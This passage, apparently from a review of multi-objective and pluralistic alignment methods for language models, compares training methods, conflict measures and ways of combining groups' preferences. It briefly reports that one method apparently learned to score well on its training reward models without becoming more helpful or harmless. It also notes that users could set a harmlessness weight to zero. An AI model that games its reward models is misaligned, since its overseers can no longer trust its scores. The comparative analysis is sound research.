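The method chooses examples by drawing a line from an ideal point, which combines the best score on each objective, through a compromise point set by the weights, and taking the examples closest to that line. In the town, the ideal point is 90 for saving and 95 for the river, and equal weights put the compromise point at 50 and 52.5. C is the closest plan on the front. F is closer to the line, but the sorting has already removed it. The method can therefore pick unsupported options such as C.

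Gu and colleagues compared it with five other methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, using Llama 2 7B. One of them, MODPO, trains a separate model for each pair of weights directly from people's comparisons, without reinforcement learning.

| Method | Hypervolume | GPU hours | Collapsed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParetoHqD | 0.75 | 56 | 7% |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.63 | 132 | 42% |
| MODPO | 0.51 | 514 | 14% |
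| Separate training for each setting | 0.38 | 2,273 | 35% |
| Rewarded soups | 0.36 | 924 | 31% |
| Multi-objective decoding | 0.35 | 924 | 50% |

An answer counts as collapsed if it repeats a phrase more than three times or has fewer than five words. Gu and colleagues' other results suggest that collapse depends mostly on the amount of data, although they attribute it to weighted sums. Training on the full dataset gave 36 per cent collapsed answers, compared with 6.7 per cent for the 100 examples with the highest weighted sums and 6.1 per cent for 100 examples chosen with the new method. The new method's clearer advantage is that it covers parts of the Pareto front that weighted sums miss.

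The hypervolumes are not fully comparable either, because MODPO and separate training had five settings each while the other methods had eleven. We also can't compare GPU hours across studies. Rewarded soups took 924 GPU hours here and 18.53 in Lee and colleagues' tests.

Each of these studies ranks its own method first or close to first. A better test is to score the answers with reward models not used in training. When Lee and colleagues did this, MAESTRO stayed ahead, but Rewards-in-Context, which came second in Gu and colleagues' table, did far worse. It had apparently learned to score well on particular reward models instead of becoming more helpful or harmless. Hypervolume can't reveal this if it is calculated with the reward models used in training.

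### Which objectives conflict enough

An adjustable weight is useful only if the objectives conflict. Tsoi and Dönmez tested whether two measurements that take little compute could predict this before training. The first, the conflict rate, is how often two objectives favour different answers to the same prompt. In the town, saving and river health favour different plans in 13 of the 15 pairs, a conflict rate of 87 per cent. The second is the correlation between the two objectives' scores across answers that the starting model writes.

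They paired helpfulness with other objectives, trained models with MODPO at several weights, and checked whether both objectives improved on the starting model.

| Objective paired with helpfulness | Who scored the data | Conflict rate | Correlation | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | People | 3% | 0.98 | All |
| Coherence | People | 7% | 0.91 | All |
| Complexity | People | 20% | 0.10 | Two of five |
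| Longer answers | People | 23% | −0.16 | One |
| Shorter answers | People | 77% | 0.16 | None |
| Honesty | GPT-4 | 18% | 0.85 | None |
| Following instructions | GPT-4 | 16% | 0.88 | None |
| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 19% | 0.81 | None |

The measurements worked well on data that people had scored. Correctness and helpfulness improved together at every weight, so users don't need to be asked to choose between them, but brevity conflicted with helpfulness.

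With data that GPT-4 had scored, the measurements predicted little conflict, yet no model improved on both objectives. This was partly because the models wrote long, repetitive answers, with some models averaging almost 1,000 words per answer. When Tsoi and Dönmez blocked the repetition, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15, which fits the predictions much better. This shows that an apparent conflict between values can come partly from a fault in how a model writes. It doesn't prove that the objectives are compatible, because blocking repetition also changed the content of the answers. The study trained each model only once and used a reward model for the final scores, so small differences may not be reliable.

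### One system for several groups

Adjustable models let each user have different weights. When several groups must share one system, developers need a way to combine the groups' weights. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, by Shapira, Xiong and Singh, describes projection optimisation, which handles rules more complicated than a weighted sum, such as maximising the worst score, by breaking them into a series of weighted sums.

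In the town example, suppose each group must get an average total of at least 57, and the town may mix plans. Under B, only the anglers fall short, with 50, so the shortest route to the target uses the anglers' weights. The best plan under those weights is E. A mix of three quarters B and one quarter E gives anglers 57, but businesses drop to 55.75 and residents to about 56.1, so the next step gives weight to those two groups, and so on. A mix of two thirds B and one third D meets the target for everyone. A chatbot can use such a mix more easily than a town can, because it answers many questions.

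Each step needs only a model for one weighted sum, which developers can approximate by combining existing models, so the method takes almost no extra training. *Projection Optimization* (2025) reports that in four of five settings testing harmlessness and helpfulness, the method came closer to the groups' target than a method that maximises the worst-off group's result. In one of these settings, the distances from the target were 0.015 and 0.261 respectively.

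The method still needs each group's weights. Shapira and colleagues suggest learning them from which objective people choose to give feedback on. That may be a poor guide to trade-offs. Anglers, for example, might comment constantly on the river because they know it best.

### Portfolios for different fairness rules

Groups may also disagree about how much to favour whoever is worst off. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, 2025) look for a small portfolio of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for each of many fairness rules. They use the power mean from the Bochum energy study, but apply it to people's utilities instead of objectives and give everyone the same weight. The exponent p sets the fairness rule. If p is 1, the mean ranks policies by the sum of utilities. As p approaches 0 it ranks them by the product, and as p falls towards minus infinity,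 by the lowest utility.

If we apply this to the groups' totals, D is best when p is 1 or 0, B is best when p is −1, and C is best when only the lowest total counts. But B is within 3 per cent of the best plan under all of these rules, so a town willing to accept that loss could build B without settling how much inequality matters.

However, the 3 per cent figure depends on where the utility scale starts. If we count each group's gain over F instead of its total utility, B can fall short by 13 per cent. A portfolio's guarantee is therefore meaningful only if people agree on what counts as zero utility.

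Kim and colleagues' algorithm starts with a very low p and finds the best policy for it. It then searches for how far p can rise before that policy is no longer good enough, adds a new policy there, and repeats until p reaches 1. The number of policies depends on how close to the best each one must be and on the ratio between the largest and smallest possible rewards, but not on the number of people. This is a big advantage over a Pareto front with one objective per person, which soon becomes too large to use.

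They tested it on dividing aid among 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster, and on choosing which women in an Indian maternal health programme should get calls from health workers. The table shows how close each portfolio came to the best possible result under the rule where it did worst.

| Policies in the portfolio | Disaster aid | Health calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 92% |
| 2 | 90% | 98% |
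| 3 | 94% | 98% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 98% |
| 5 | 100% | 99% |

Five policies chosen at random reached only about 63 per cent in each case. Results were less steady in a simulated taxi service, falling from 97 per cent with three policies to 87 per cent with eight, probably because training didn't always find the best policy for a rule. None of the three tests involved language models, and in all of them the algorithm chose from a limited set of existing policies.

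These rules also treat everyone alike, so a portfolio can help people who disagree about inequality, but not businesses and anglers when each group thinks it should count for more.

### Different kinds of pluralism

The methods that developers often call "pluralistic alignment" solve different problems. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) separates three goals, illustrated by the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets. Under Overton pluralism, a system presents the range of views people hold. Under steerable pluralism, it follows a stated perspective, such as putting access for people with limited mobility first. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as people in the population would.

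Merged models and models that take objective weights as input are steerable. They should be tested on whether their answers match the chosen setting, so covering a wide Pareto front isn't enough. An adviser that explains the case for each of the town's plans is closer to Overton pluralism.

To achieve distributional pluralism, Shapira and colleagues describe training a set of reward models instead of one. If two thirds of raters prefer one answer to another, two thirds of the reward models should score it higher. A system can then pick a reward model at random for each answer, and its answers will reflect how the raters' opinions are split.

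Making one decision for everybody is a different goal from these. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, use the term jury pluralism for systems that consider everyone with a stake and maximise some measure of their combined welfare. The town faces this problem, and projection optimisation and portfolios address it.

Wu and Bodhwani add that a developer must say whose preferences count. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other favour an option. A model that swaps the two figures still matches the overall share of 50 per cent but misrepresents both groups.

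### Who sets the weights

The experiments on language models use two or three objectives, each a reward model's score. Vamplew and colleagues report that most multi-objective methods are efficient only for about two to four objectives, but one well-known theory of human values lists ten. Treating each affected person as a separate objective would require far more objectives.

Adding objectives wouldn't turn the scores into utilities, because raters' judgments of an answer don't measure how much that answer matters to the people it affects. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the consensus their method finds is only as reliable as the reward models it uses.

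An adjustable weight works best when the result affects only the user. Someone who prefers jokes to detail can choose more humour without making anyone else worse off. But harmlessness often protects other people. One of Lee and colleagues' sample prompts asks the model to be 80 per cent harmless and 20 per cent helpful, then asks how to make a bomb. A user who can type that instruction can also set harmlessness to zero. Tsoi and Dönmez warn of this risk and leave it to governance and the people affected to decide which trade-offs to offer.

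Vamplew and colleagues suggest that the people affected could vote on which policy from the front a system should use, though they note that this takes time and has the usual weaknesses of voting. They also describe an agent that watches a person's reactions, apologises when the person seems displeased, and switches to a policy that fits better. That could work well for a household robot, but at a waterworks the agent would adapt to the operator in the control room and not to the anglers downstream.

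A group could instead agree on limits and let users choose within them. For example, everyone might accept a minimum weight for harmlessness, even if they disagree about the best setting above it. The town's range of 0.4 to 0.6 for saving is similar. This approach suits a chatbot because each user can have a different setting. The waterworks can have only one setting at a time, so the town would still have to choose it.
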